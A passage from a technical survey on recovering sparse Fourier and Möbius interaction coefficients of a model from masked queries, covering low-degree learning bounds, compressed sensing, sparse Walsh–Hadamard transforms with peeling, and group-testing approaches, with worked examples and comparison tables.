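The function only needs to have a low-degree approximation with a small mean squared error, as *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains. It does not have to have degree d exactly. Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved that such an approximation exists for Boolean circuits of constant depth, with a degree that grows only polylogarithmically in n.

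Each estimate has a small error, but there are about n^d of them and the errors add up. Eskenazis and Ivanisvili (2021), in *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries*, give the number of random masks as

N = (2n^d/ε) · log(2n^d/δ)

for a mean squared error of ε. For 1,000 features, pairs only, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 380 million. If f has degree exactly 2 and its outputs are free of noise, the 500,501 chosen queries that measure every pair directly would determine it completely.

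About 3,700 random masks are enough to estimate all 500,501 coefficients to within 0.1 each with 99% probability, because the number of masks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of coefficients. The difficulty is that the small errors add up, and the total squared error of the resulting sum could be as large as 136, even though the function's mean square is at most 1.

### A logarithmic number of random masks

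Eskenazis and Ivanisvili estimate every coefficient to within b and set to zero every estimate smaller than b·(1 + √(d+1)) in absolute value, which removes most of them. They then add up the remaining terms. For d = 2, the cutoff is about 2.7b.

This works only if the discarded coefficients have a small total, which orthogonality does not guarantee. Orthogonality limits the sum of the squares to 1, but a million coefficients of 0.001 each would meet that limit and still all fall below the cutoff.

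This cannot happen because f is bounded between −1 and 1. When d = 1, f is a constant plus a weighted sum of single-feature parities, and some mask gives all the weighted parities the same sign. On that mask or its complement, the magnitude of the output is at least the sum of the parities' absolute coefficients, so that sum cannot exceed 1. If a thousand features each had a coefficient of 1/√1000, the squared coefficients would sum to 1, but the output would reach about 31.6 in magnitude.

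The Bohnenblust–Hille inequality, which dates from the 1930s, extends this to higher degrees. For every function of degree at most d with outputs between −1 and 1,

( Σ |F(T)|^(2d/(d+1)) )^((d+1)/2d) ≤ B_d,

where the constant B_d does not depend on n. The exponent 2d/(d+1) is 1 for d = 1, 4/3 for d = 2 and 3/2 for d = 3. Because it is always below 2, small coefficients count for more than they do in a sum of squares. If all pairs of n features shared a total squared weight of 1 equally, the left side for d = 2 would grow like √n, so for large n no bounded function can look like that. The inequality limits both the number of coefficients that survive the cutoff and the total weight of those that do not.

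The resulting theorem is that

N = exp(C·d^(3/2)·√(log d)) · ε^−(d+1) · log(n/δ)

random masks suffice, where C is a universal constant. Before this result, the best exponent of n was d − 1, due to Iyer, Rao and colleagues. The dependence on n is as good as it can be, up to constants. With no more than log2 n random masks, there is a chance of at least 1/n that two given features are kept or hidden together in every mask, and then no method can tell which of them drives the output.

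The number of masks needed grows steeply with d. The factor exp(C·d^(3/2)·√(log d)) comes from raising the best known bound on B_d to the power 2d, and each additional order of interaction multiplies the number by another 1/ε. For 1,000 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the explicit formula in the proof gives about 15 million masks for d = 2 and 290 million for d = 3, even if B_d had its smallest possible value of 1. For d = 2, doubling the number of features adds only about 8% to the number of masks, but it would quadruple the number for the low-degree algorithm.

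Another problem is that ε is relative to the largest model output, while faithfulness (R²) is relative to the variance. Suppose a logit ranges from −10 to 10 over all masks but has a standard deviation of 1. After the logit is scaled to the required range, its variance is 0.01, so an R² of 0.9 means ε = 0.001. For d = 2, that takes a million times as many masks as ε = 0.1. These are worst-case guarantees, and an actual model may need far fewer masks, but the guarantees alone don't show that a few tens of thousands of runs are enough.

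The computing time does not improve either, because the method still estimates all of the roughly n^d coefficients before discarding most of them. Doing much better in general would require finding a noisy parity of d features from random examples in far fewer than n^d steps. Whether this is possible is a long-standing open problem.

The thresholding step also applies beyond masks that only keep or hide inputs. *Quantum and classical low-degree learning via a dimension-free Remez inequality* (2023) states it for any list of numbers that satisfies a Bohnenblust–Hille-type bound, and uses it for inputs that take more than two values.

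### Compressed sensing

If f has only s nonzero coefficients, a learner can use this sparsity and does not need f to be bounded. In *Learning Fourier Sparse Set Functions*, Stobbe and Krause (2012) assume that the nonzero coefficients lie in a known collection of candidates, such as all sets of at most d features. They prove that, with high probability, O(s·log⁴n) uniformly random masks are enough to recover any such function exactly.

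The problem can be written as a table with a row for each mask the learner queries and a column for each candidate set. Each entry is the value of that set's parity pattern on that mask, either +1 or −1. The outputs of f are a weighted sum of s columns, and the learner has to find which ones. The table has far more columns than rows, so infinitely many weighted sums would fit the outputs if any number of columns were allowed.

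The restricted isometry property requires every combination of up to 2s columns to have nearly the length it would have if those columns were orthogonal. Two different functions with s nonzero coefficients each differ by such a combination. The difference cannot have length zero, so the two functions cannot give the same outputs on the masks. A somewhat stronger version of the property guarantees that the sparse solution also has the smallest sum of absolute coefficients of all functions that match the outputs, so standard optimization can find it. LASSO is the version of this optimization that allows for noise.

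Parities, unlike ANDs, meet the condition on random masks, because a large enough sample nearly preserves their orthogonality.

Stobbe and Krause illustrate the result with graphs. For a set S of vertices, let f(S) be the total weight of the edges that join S to the rest of the graph. Each edge of weight w contributes w/2 to the constant and −w/2 to the coefficient of the parity of its two endpoints, so f has one coefficient per edge plus a constant. A learner can therefore recover the whole graph from the values of O(|E|·log⁴|V|) cuts, where |E| is the number of edges and |V| the number of vertices.

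The fourth power of the logarithm makes this bound useless at moderate sizes. With 1,000 features, there are p = 500,501 candidate sets of up to two features. If 100 of them are interactions, s·log⁴p is about three million, more than the number of candidates. *Efficiently Learning Fourier Sparse Set Functions* (Amrollahi, Zandieh and colleagues, 2019) cites a later improvement to s·log²s·log n for graphs, which is about 15,000 here before constants.

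Compressed sensing saves queries but not computing time, because the optimization still has to examine every column of a table with one row per mask and one column per candidate interaction. Amrollahi and colleagues estimate that one standard solver takes at least about s·n^d time. With n = 1,000, 10,000 masks and interactions up to order three, the table has 167 million columns and takes 208 gigabytes at one bit per entry. At order five, it would take about ten petabytes. Their own algorithm avoids building the table by hashing the coefficients. It uses O(s·d·log n) chosen queries and runs in time nearly linear in n. They report that it learned sparse graphs of about 800 vertices in two seconds, whereas earlier methods managed about 100 vertices in similar time.

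### A counting bound

No method can use fewer queries than it takes to tell the possible functions apart. Let M be the number of sets of at most d features. There are "M choose s" ways to place s coefficients among them, so naming the right placement takes

log2 (M choose s) ≈ s·log2(M/s)

bits or slightly more. If one output provides at most c bits, the learner needs at least log2(M choose s)/c queries, however cleverly it chooses the masks.

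For 1,000 features, interactions up to order five and 100 coefficients, M is 8.3 trillion and the placement takes about 3,770 bits. The number of bits each output provides depends on its precision. If every nonzero coefficient is +1 or −1, each output is a sum of 100 signs, so it takes one of 101 values and provides at most 6.66 bits. The signs of the coefficients add 100 bits to the placement, for a total of about 3,870, so the learner needs at least 581 queries. The best algorithms need on the order of s·d·log2 n queries, which gives the roughly 5,000 mentioned earlier.

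Erginbas and colleagues apply the same argument to ANDs whose coefficients are whole numbers from 1 to s, and get a lower bound of order s·d·log(n/d)/log s.

This count gives a bound only if outputs have limited precision, because an exact real number can carry any amount of information. Real outputs have rounding errors, and the many small coefficients that a sparse method ignores act much like noise. If the noise were Gaussian, an output could carry at most ½·log2(1 + signal variance/noise variance) bits. A surrogate with an R² of 0.9 has a variance ratio of 9, which gives 1.66 bits per query and raises the minimum in the example to about 2,270 queries. That figure is only a guide, since the ignored part of a deterministic model is not Gaussian noise.

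### The query channel

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, apply this reasoning to LIME and to KernelSHAP, the standard method for estimating SHAP scores. They treat an explanation as a message sent over a noisy channel, where each query carries a limited amount of information. In their main model, which has no interactions, the output is the sum of the kept features' scores plus Gaussian noise, and only s of the n scores are nonzero.

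The capacity C is the most information that one output can carry about the scores. If the message requires more than C bits per query, the probability of error provably tends to 1 as the message and the number of queries grow. This holds for any decoding method and any way of choosing the masks, including adaptively. The number of queries must therefore exceed roughly (s/C)·log2(n/s).

The paper also claims that any larger number of queries is enough for the best possible decoder. That cannot be right in general, because C includes information about the size of the scores as well as about which features have them. Suppose one feature among 1,000 is important, its score is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. The formula gives about three queries, but finding the feature takes at least ten, because each output shows only whether the mask kept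 that feature and so can at most halve the list of candidates.

The experiments are small. The main one has 12 features, two of them with nonzero scores, and the noise again has a standard deviation of 0.1. Karakaya and Ercetin compared three decoders: an exhaustive search over all 66 pairs, LASSO, and ordinary least squares. The exhaustive search began to succeed near the predicted number of queries, LASSO needed more, and least squares needed the most. This confirms that sparse decoding helps and that LASSO is not optimal, but neither matters much in practice with so few features.

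Another experiment used a photograph of an astronaut and a simulated model that added up the brightness of the face region. With 300 queries, explanations matched the true region well when the image had far fewer than 150 segments, and deteriorated as the number of segments approached 300. Karakaya and Ercetin interpret the drop as the information limit. But the decoder was a ridge regression, which fits one unknown per segment and would break down near 300 unknowns regardless of that limit. In a similar test, LASSO's results also deteriorated where the theory predicted, though this does not show that every decoder would fail.

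The experiment most relevant to interactions replaced the noise with pairwise terms. As these grew to the size of the single-feature effects, LASSO and ridge regression both stopped finding the right features reliably, and the error rate levelled off above zero. Karakaya and Ercetin treat the pairwise terms as interference that uses up channel capacity. But the error floor comes from fitting a linear formula to a nonlinear function. The outputs contained no noise, so a decoder that also considered pairs could recover both the single-feature effects and the interactions with enough queries.

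The table lists the bounds, where p is the number of candidate sets, θ the smallest coefficient to find, ε the mean squared error, δ the probability of failure and c the number of bits per output.

| Method | Masks | Queries | Running time | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldreich–Levin, Kushilevitz–Mansour | chosen, in n rounds | O((n/θ⁶)·log(n/(δθ))) | polynomial in n and 1/θ | bounded outputs; any order |
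| Low-degree algorithm | random | (2n^d/ε)·log(2n^d/δ) | about n^d per mask | bounded; close to degree d |
| Eskenazis and Ivanisvili | random | exp(C·d^(3/2)·√(log d))·ε^−(d+1)·log(n/δ) | about n^d per mask | bounded; degree at most d |
| Compressed sensing (Stobbe and Krause) | random | O(s·log⁴p) | at least about s·n^d | s nonzero coefficients in a known list of candidates |
| Hashing (Amrollahi and colleagues) | chosen in advance | O(s·d·log n) | O(s·n·log²s·log n·log d) | s nonzero coefficients of order at most d |
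| Counting bound | any | at least log2(p choose s)/c | not limited | s coefficients among p candidates |
| Query channel (Karakaya and Ercetin) | any | more than about (s/C)·log2(n/s) | not limited | single-feature effects plus Gaussian noise |

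## How does a sparse Walsh–Hadamard transform find the few large coefficients?

A sparse Walsh–Hadamard transform computes the large Fourier coefficients of a function from a small, structured set of its values. It sorts all 2^n coefficients into a modest number of bins, computes the sum in each bin from a few queries, and looks for bins that contain only one large coefficient. All the masks can be fixed in advance, whereas the Goldreich–Levin search needs a new round of queries for every feature. Unlike the low-degree algorithm and compressed sensing, the transform does not go through a list of candidate sets.

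Scheibler, Haghighatshoar and Vetterli (2013) worked out the scheme for noise-free data in *A Fast Hadamard Transform for Signals with Sub-linear Sparsity*. Li, Bradley and colleagues (2015) extended it to noisy data in *SPRIGHT*, and Amrollahi and colleagues removed the assumption that the coefficients lie at random positions. Kannan Ramchandran, who co-wrote *SPRIGHT*, later co-wrote *SPEX*, which uses the same scheme.

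### Aliasing and shifting

Write a mask as a 0/1 vector m and a set of features as a 0/1 vector k. The dot product m·k, taken modulo 2, is 1 when the mask keeps an odd number of the features in the set. The Fourier expansion then reads

f(m) = Σ (−1)^(m·k) F(k), summed over all k.

Now choose a matrix M of zeros and ones with b rows and n columns. Each row is a mask, and adding some of the rows modulo 2 gives another mask, which keeps the features that appear in an odd number of those rows. If the vector ℓ marks the chosen rows, the new mask is M^T·ℓ. There are 2^b such masks, and the algorithm queries f on all of them. Since (M^T·ℓ)·k equals ℓ·(Mk),

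f(M^T·ℓ) = Σ (−1)^(ℓ·Mk) F(k), summed over all k.

The sign depends on k only through the short vector j = Mk. All coefficients with the same j therefore enter every query with the same sign, and these queries cannot separate them. Collecting them into one sum gives

f(M^T·ℓ) = Σ (−1)^(ℓ·j) U(j), summed over all j,

U(j) = Σ F(k), summed over all k with Mk = j.

This is an ordinary Fourier expansion with b variables in place of n, so a small transform of the 2^b outputs returns the sums:

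U(j) = 2^−b Σ (−1)^(ℓ·j) f(M^T·ℓ), summed over all ℓ.

Each U(j) is the sum of the coefficients in one bin, and this summing is called aliasing. With b = 8, 256 queries give the sums of 256 bins. A rule that assigns every set to a bin, as M does here, is called a hash.

The other identity concerns toggling features. Take a set p and flip its features in every mask, keeping those that were hidden and hiding those that were kept. Then

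f(m + p) = Σ (−1)^(m·k) · (−1)^(p·k) F(k).

The shift leaves the size of every coefficient alone and reverses its sign if the set k shares an odd number of features with p. Applied to the bins, this gives

U_p(j) = Σ (−1)^(p·k) F(k), summed over all k with Mk = j.

The shift changes the signs of coefficients within a bin but leaves them in the same bin. The sign changes show how many large coefficients the bin holds and which sets they correspond to.

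### The example function in four bins

The made-up function f = 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3 has Fourier coefficients 1.75 on the empty set, −1 on {1}, −0.75 on {2} and on {3}, and 0.75 on {2,3}. Let the matrix M have rows 1010 and 0110.

| ℓ | Mask M^T·ℓ | Features kept | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0000 | none | 0 |
| 10 | 1010 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 01 | 0110 | 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 1100 | 1 and 2 | 2 |

The small transform of the outputs 0, 2, 3, 2 gives four bins. One is U(10) = (0 − 2 + 3 − 2)/4 = −0.25, and the other three are 1.75, −0.75 and −0.75.

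The bin of a set depends on whether the set contains an odd number of features from {1,3} and an odd number from {2,3}. The sets {1} and {2,3} both go to bin 10 because each contains an odd number of features from {1,3} and an even number from {2,3}. Their coefficients add up to −1 + 0.75 = −0.25. Someone who saw only the four bin sums would mistake these two coefficients for a single small one.

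Shifting by feature 1 uses the masks 1000, 0010, 1110 and 0100, with outputs 2, 0, 5 and 0. Bin 10 changes from −0.25 to (2 − 0 + 5 − 0)/4 = 1.75, because the coefficient for {1} changes sign and the one for {2,3} does not. A single coefficient would have stayed at −0.25 or changed to +0.25, so the change in size shows that coefficients have collided in this bin. The table gives every bin for every single-feature shift.

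| Bin | Large coefficients inside | No shift | Shift by 1 | Shift by 2 | Shift by 3 | Shift by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | ∅ | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 01 | {2} | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 11 | {3} | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 10 | {1} and {2,3} | −0.25 | 1.75 | −1.75 | −1.75 | −0.25 |

Bins 00, 01 and 11 have the same absolute value under every shift, so each is a singleton. A shift by feature i reverses a singleton's sign exactly when its set contains i. Bin 01 changes sign only under the shift by feature 2, so its coefficient belongs to {2}, and its unshifted value is the coefficient.

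Reading an index this way takes n shifts, one per feature. Scheibler and colleagues need only n − b, because the bin number already gives b bits of information about the set. In the example, the shifts by features 1 and 4 would have been enough.

### When the singleton test is wrong

If a bin holds two large coefficients, a and b, the test always detects that there is more than one. Their sets differ in some feature i, so shifting by i changes the sum from a + b to a − b or b − a, which has a different size because a and b are both nonzero. With three or more coefficients, the sizes can agree by coincidence. Scheibler and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the coefficients come from a continuous distribution, which they call a very mild assumption.

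This assumption is not mild for functions that contain ANDs, because the Fourier coefficients of an AND all have the same size. Suppose the matrix for the made-up function has the rows 1000 and 0001. Bin 00 then holds the coefficients of ∅, {2}, {3} and {2,3}, which sum to 1.75 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.75 = 1. A shift by feature 2 also gives 1.75 + 0.75 − 0.75 − 0.75 = 1, as do shifts by features 1, 3 and 4. The bin therefore passes the test as a lone coefficient of 1 on the empty set, and the decoder returns 2·x1 without detecting that anything is missing.

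The error goes undetected because none of the queries keeps features 2 and 3 together. A shift by both gives 4 and reveals the error. A random shift, which toggles each feature with probability 1/2, includes both features a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues use random shifts to verify singletons in their noisy version, and a few random shifts would protect the exact version too.

### Peeling

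To resolve bin 10, the algorithm hashes the coefficients again with a different matrix, M′, whose rows are 1000 and 0100. The masks 0000, 1000, 0100 and 1100 give the outputs 0, 2, 0 and 2, and the bins are as follows.

| Bin of M′ | Large coefficients inside | No shift |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | ∅ and {3} | 1 |
| 10 | {1} | −1 |
| 01 | {2} and {2,3} | 0 |
| 11 | none | 0 |

Bin 10 is now a singleton, with the coefficient −1 on {1}. Subtracting −1 from the collision in the original hash leaves −0.25 + 1 = 0.75. The algorithm makes the same subtraction in the shifted copies, using the sign that each shift gives to {1}. The remaining values are 0.75, 0.75, −0.75, −0.75 and 0.75, so this bin is now a singleton too. Its sign changes for features 2 and 3, so the last coefficient is 0.75 on {2,3}.

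Bin 01 of M′ sums to zero although it contains two large coefficients. A shift by feature 3 turns the zero into −1.5, so a bin counts as empty only if it is zero for every shift. This bin also gives a shorter way to find the last coefficient, because subtracting the −0.75 already found for {2} from the unshifted sum leaves 0.75 for {2,3}.

The general procedure repeats these steps.

1. Compute every bin of every hash, for every shift.
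2. Find the singletons, and read off the set and value of each.
3. Subtract each recovered coefficient, with the right sign for each shift, from the bins that contain it in all the hashes.
4. Test the changed bins again, and stop when no new singleton appears.

If every bin is then zero, the algorithm has recovered the whole spectrum. If the remaining nonzero bins each hold two or more coefficients, it has failed, but it keeps the coefficients it has already found.

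Engineers decode certain error-correcting codes this way. A sender adds check bits to a message, each the XOR of a few message bits, and the channel erases some of the message. When a check covers only one missing bit, the receiver can solve for that bit, substitute it into the other checks, and repeat. In the sparse transform, the nonzero coefficients correspond to the missing bits and the bins to the checks. The receiver knows which bits are missing, but the transform must also find the positions of the nonzero coefficients, which it does using the shifts.

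### Where the saving begins

With C hashes of B bins and n shifts plus the unshifted copy, the number of queries is

C · B · (n + 1).

The example has two hashes, four bins and four features, so it uses 40 queries, more than the 16 that would determine the function completely. Only 14 of the 40 masks are different, but that is just two fewer than 16.

Each extra feature that has no effect adds a zero to every row of M and M′ and requires one more shift. At n = 5, the formula gives 48 queries, more than the 2^5 = 32 needed for the full transform. At n = 6 it gives 56 instead of 64, and at n = 20 it gives 168 instead of about a million. For 100 coefficients with three hashes of 128 bins, the formula gives 384·(n + 1) queries, which is below 2^n from n = 13 onwards.

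However, using fewer than 2^n queries is a weak standard. For 1,000 features, the same formula gives 384,384 queries, not much below the 499,500 pairs of features. Most of those queries come from the 1,000 shifts.

### How many bins peeling needs

The number of bins has to be large enough for singletons to keep appearing. Suppose s coefficients fall at random into B bins in each of three hashes, so that a bin holds β = s/B of them on average. Take one coefficient and one of its three bins. The coefficient stays in that bin as long as each of its other two bins contains some other unresolved coefficient. If p is the probability that a coefficient is still unresolved in this sense, a bin contains another one with probability 1 − e^(−βp), and the next pass gives

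p_new = (1 − e^(−βp))².

Li and colleagues iterate this recursion, called density evolution in coding theory, from p = 1. With β = 2, about 35% of the coefficients are alone in at least one bin at the start. The probability p falls to 0.75, 0.60, 0.49, 0.39, 0.29 and, after a few more passes, nearly to zero. With β = 3, p stops falling at 0.85, and about 78% of the coefficients are never recovered.

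The switch happens at β ≈ 2.46. For three hashes, Li and colleagues give the minimum as 0.4073 bins per coefficient in each hash. Across all three hashes, that is 1.2219 bins per coefficient, or about 0.82 coefficients per bin. For 100 coefficients, 41 bins per hash would be enough in the limit, and the next power of two is 64.

The same number appears in the theory of data structures. *Invertible Bloom Lookup Tables* (2011) describes a program that adds each entry to several random cells of a table and later lists the entries by peeling cells that hold only one. It shows that this succeeds unless the random assignment has a "2-core", a group of entries in which every occupied cell holds at least two. *Count-min sketch with variable number of hash functions* (2023) puts the threshold at about 0.818 entries per cell for three hash functions and 0.772 for four. The fourth hash lowers the threshold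 slightly because every coefficient then also occupies a bin in a fourth set. With two hashes the threshold is only 0.5, and even below it a small fraction of the entries can remain unrecovered.

These thresholds are limits for a large number of coefficients. They also assume that each coefficient's bins are chosen independently, which the hash j = Mk does not guarantee. *Dense Peelable Random Uniform Hypergraphs* (2019) notes that the fully random model has worked well in practice even though most practical hash functions are not perfectly independent. But that experience comes from ordinary hash tables and may not carry over to matrix hashes, which have a different structure.

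Because the hash is linear, the bin of {2,3} is the sum modulo 2 of the bins of {2} and {3}. If {2} and {3} land in the same bin, {2,3} must land in bin 00 with the empty set. More generally, either every coefficient of an AND shares a bin with another of its coefficients, or none does. For an AND of five features, which has 32 coefficients, a random matrix with 256 bins puts all 32 in different bins in about 88% of cases. In the other 12%, they all collide with at least one other. If this happens in all three hashes, which has a probability of about 0.16%, peeling cannot separate them. With fully independent hashing, the chance that some of the 32 get stuck is only about 0.003%. Both risks are small for a single AND, but they show that the 0.82 is only a guide for the functions that matter here.

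### Where the coefficients are allowed to lie

Scheibler and colleagues and Li and colleagues use fixed, very simple matrices, so the independence they need has to come from the coefficients. Their theorems assume that each nonzero coefficient sits at a uniformly random position among all 2^n sets. With 1,000 features, a typical random set has about 500 members, so the theorems cover functions whose interactions nearly all involve hundreds of features. Sparse explanations instead assume that interactions involve only a few features.

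Their matrices also fail on low-order functions. When the function is very sparse, a coefficient's bin in each hash depends only on which features from a short block are in its set. With 128 bins, the three hashes would use features 1–7, 8–14 and 15–21. Suppose the function has 100 pairwise interactions among 1,000 features. About 96 of them involve none of those 21 features, so their coefficients all go to bin 0 in every hash.

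For functions with more coefficients, Scheibler and colleagues use longer blocks. In one design, they divide the features into thirds and let each hash read two of the thirds. They prove that the smallest arrangement that stops peeling has eight coefficients at the corners of a cube, which is very unlikely when the coefficients are at random positions. But an AND of three features, one from each third, has eight Fourier coefficients in this arrangement. Each hash ignores one of the three features and so merges the eight coefficients into four pairs. With 21 features, about a quarter of all three-way ANDs have one feature in each third.

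Li and colleagues say that the random-position assumption is essential to their analysis but can be relaxed to other distributions. They also tested the algorithm on data that violate the assumption, using cut functions of random hypergraphs with 50 to 400 nodes and up to nine hyperedges of at most six nodes. A cut function has nonzero coefficients only on even-sized subsets of the hyperedges, so its coefficients are low-order and tightly clustered. Li and colleagues report that the noiseless algorithm recovered them with a number of queries proportional to s·n. This is encouraging, but hypergraphs with so few hyperedges are a mild test.

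Amrollahi and colleagues criticise the assumption because it does not hold for cut functions or decision trees, and they randomise the matrix instead. If every entry of M is a fair coin flip, any two different sets k and k′ share a bin with probability exactly 1/B, because M(k + k′) has to be zero in all b rows. This holds wherever the coefficients lie, so the probability that a given coefficient collides with at least one other is at most s/B.

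This guarantee covers only pairs of coefficients, which is too weak for the peeling analysis, so the algorithm does not rely on that analysis. It hashes the coefficients once, recovers those that are alone in their buckets, subtracts them, and then hashes the rest with a new random matrix. Each round should leave at most an eighth of the remaining coefficients, so about log s rounds suffice.

This design needs more bins. The lemma for a single round bounds the failure probability by 32·s/B, so it is informative only with more than 32 bins per coefficient, compared with 1.22 for peeling. Later work mixes the two designs. *SPEX*, by Kang and colleagues, uses random matrices but peels across three fixed hashes, a combination that neither theorem covers.

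### Fewer shifts

There are about 8.3 trillion sets of at most five features among 1,000, so about 43 yes-or-no answers could identify one. The n single-feature shifts give 1,000 answers. Each shift p shows whether the set shares an odd number of features with p, and these answers are more informative when p contains more features.

If the set has a single member, the method of Amrollahi and colleagues finds it by binary search. With eight features numbered 0 to 7, it shifts by {1,3,5,7}, by {2,3,6,7} and by {4,5,6,7}, which are the features whose numbers have a 1 in the first, second and third binary digits from the right, respectively. If the first and third shifts change the sign and the second does not, the feature is number 5, or 101 in binary. For 1,000 features this takes ten shifts, plus one by all features together to check whether there is a feature to find.

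For a set with up to d members, the algorithm scatters the features at random into a number of groups proportional to d. Most members end up alone in their group, where binary search finds them. The algorithm then removes the members it has found and scatters the remaining features again, into half as many groups. This is peeling applied to the members of a single set. It takes on the order of d·log n shifts, which gives the total of O(s·d·log n) queries.

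The constants in the proof are large, though. For d = 5, the proof requires 1,024 groups in the first scattering and 2,016 across all scatterings. With 1,000 features, each group needs 11 shifts, for a total of 22,176, while the plain method needs 1,000. The logarithmic method needs fewer shifts only beyond roughly 34,000 features.

*SPEX* takes its shifts from a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code, and needs about 50 of them for d = 5 and 1,000 features. With three hashes of 128 bins, this reduces the number of queries for 100 coefficients from 384,384 to about 19,600.

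### Noise

For a real model, no two bin values are exactly equal in size, because every bin also contains many small coefficients. Li and colleagues treat these as random noise and replace the exact comparison with thresholds. They call a bin empty if the mean square of its values over all the shifts is about what noise alone would produce. Otherwise they look for the set and coefficient that best explain the values, subtract their contribution, and accept the bin as a singleton if only noise seems to remain. The user must know the noise variance to set the thresholds. For a language model, this means knowing the total size of the small coefficients before finding the large ones.

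Noise also corrupts the signs that the algorithm uses to read the set. Averaging over the B masks of a hash divides the noise variance by B. If there are as many bins as coefficients, and the coefficients are equally large, a singleton bin has the same signal-to-noise ratio as the model's output. A surrogate with an R² of 0.9 corresponds to a ratio of 9, and with Gaussian noise about one sign in 740 would then be wrong. Reading a set among 1,000 features takes 1,000 signs, so all of them would be right only about a quarter of the time. At an R² of 0.5, one sign in six would be wrong.

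*SPRIGHT* has two remedies. The simpler one adds each of the n single-feature shifts to many random shifts and takes a majority vote for each feature, which needs on the order of n² shifts. The other chooses the shifts so that the signs encode the set in an error-correcting code, and a decoder corrects the wrong signs. This needs only on the order of n shifts, the same as without noise apart from a constant factor.

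Li and colleagues tested signals with 2^14 = 16,384 values and 10, 20 or 40 nonzero coefficients at random positions. The majority-vote version was more robust to noise, but by their formula it drew 18,816 samples for 10 coefficients, more than the whole signal contains. The coded version drew 2,688. With 15 features instead of 14, the majority-vote version would need 21,600 samples for 10 coefficients, fewer than the signal's 32,768 values. But the number of samples grows with the square of the number of features, and with 100 coefficients and 1,000 features it would reach 768 million.

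The coded version has a different weakness on masked models. It finds the sign of the coefficient itself by repeating the unshifted queries n times and taking a majority vote. A deterministic model returns the same outputs every time, so the vote adds no information. The sign would have to come from several different shifts instead.

Amrollahi and colleagues give a robust algorithm that makes no assumptions about the noise, which could even be adversarial. With probability 9/10, it returns a function whose squared error is at most (1 + δ)·E, where E is the squared error of the best approximation with s terms of order at most d, and δ is a constant that the user sets. If the best such surrogate has an R² of 0.9, then with δ = 1 the algorithm finds one with an R² of at least 0.8. If the best surrogate has an R² of only 0.3, as can happen when the spectrum is dense, the guarantee is almost worthless.

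The table compares the algorithms in the notation used here, with s coefficients and n features.

| Algorithm | Queries | Running time | Positions of the coefficients | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheibler and colleagues | O(s·(n − log s)) | O(s·log s·(n − log s)) | uniformly random | none |
| SPRIGHT, majority vote | O(s·n²) | O(s·n³) | uniformly random | independent Gaussian |
| SPRIGHT, coded shifts | O(s·n) | O(s·n²) | uniformly random | independent Gaussian |
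| Amrollahi and colleagues, exact | O(s·d·log n) | O(s·n·log²s·log n·log d) | any, order at most d | none |
| Amrollahi and colleagues, robust | O(s·d·log n·log(d·log n)) | the exact time, with further logarithmic factors | any, for terms of order at most d | any |

The *SPRIGHT* theorem also assumes that all nonzero coefficients have the same size, although Li and colleagues say that the proof extends to any finite set of values. All these algorithms either use random masks or assume that the nonzero coefficients are in random positions. *Nearly Optimal Deterministic Algorithm for Sparse Walsh-Hadamard Transform* (2015) gives a method without randomness. Its running time grows only slightly faster than linearly in s, but includes a factor of n raised to an unspecified power.

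### Features with more than two values

A masked word is either present or absent, but a position in an RNA molecule can hold any of four bases. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Computing Sparse Fourier Transforms of q-ary Functions*, extend the scheme to features with q values each. The complex q-th roots of 1 replace the signs +1 and −1, and aliasing, shifting and peeling work as before. The algorithm needs O(s·n) evaluations and O(s·n²·log q) computing steps, again assuming sparsity. They describe the usual alternative, encoding each feature as several binary ones, as inefficient and fundamentally incompatible with the existing sparse transforms.

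*Efficient Algorithm for Sparse Fourier Transform of Generalized q-ary Functions* (Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh, 2025) lets each feature have a different number of possible values, as in medical records that mix yes-or-no answers with graded ones. Its method used 16 times fewer samples than earlier algorithms on synthetic functions, and up to 13 times fewer on models that diagnose heart disease or predict how well proteins work. An explainer for language models could use the same extension if it replaced words with one of several alternatives as well as deleting them.

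## How are AND-type interactions recovered from masked queries?

When a model runs on a masked input, its output is the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all subsets of the unmasked features. Masking a group of features therefore removes every interaction that contains at least one of them. For example, if f = 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3, masking features 3 and 4 together lowers the output from 5 to 2. The drop of 3 is the sum of the coefficients of all interactions that contain feature 3 or feature 4.

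In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues describe this as a form of group testing, which Robert Dorfman proposed in 1943 as a way to screen soldiers for syphilis. A laboratory mixes blood from many soldiers and tests the mixture once. A negative result means that none of them is infected, and a positive one means that at least one is. If infections are rare, this takes far fewer tests than testing each soldier separately.

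Here the features correspond to the soldiers, and the members of an unknown interaction correspond to the infected ones. Masking a pool of features removes the interaction from the output exactly when the pool contains at least one of its members, so each query tests the pool for members. But a model has many interactions, and each query tests them all at once and returns only the total weight of those that remain. An algorithm therefore has to separate the interactions as well as identify their members. Kang and colleagues do this with masks fixed in advance, while Erginbas and colleagues choose each mask based on earlier results.

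### Sorting interactions with fixed masks

The fixed-mask algorithm, the Sparse Möbius Transform, resembles the sparse Walsh–Hadamard transform. It chooses b pools of features and queries the model on all 2^b combinations of masked and unmasked pools. A small Möbius transform of the outputs gives 2^b bin sums. An interaction's bin depends on which pools contain at least one of its features, whereas in the Walsh–Hadamard version it depends on which pools contain an odd number of them.

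With the pools {1} and {2}, the made-up function outputs 0 when both pools are masked, 3 when only {1} is masked, 2 when only {2} is masked and 5 when neither is masked. The coefficients of sets that touch {2} but not {1} therefore sum to 3 − 0 = 3, and those of sets that touch {1} but not {2} sum to 2 − 0 = 2. The coefficients of sets that touch both sum to 5 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 0.

To find out which sets are in the bins, the algorithm repeats the four queries with one more feature masked each time.

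| Bin | No extra mask | Also mask 1 | Also mask 2 | Also mask 3 | Also mask 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| touches neither pool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| touches {2} only | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| touches {1} only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
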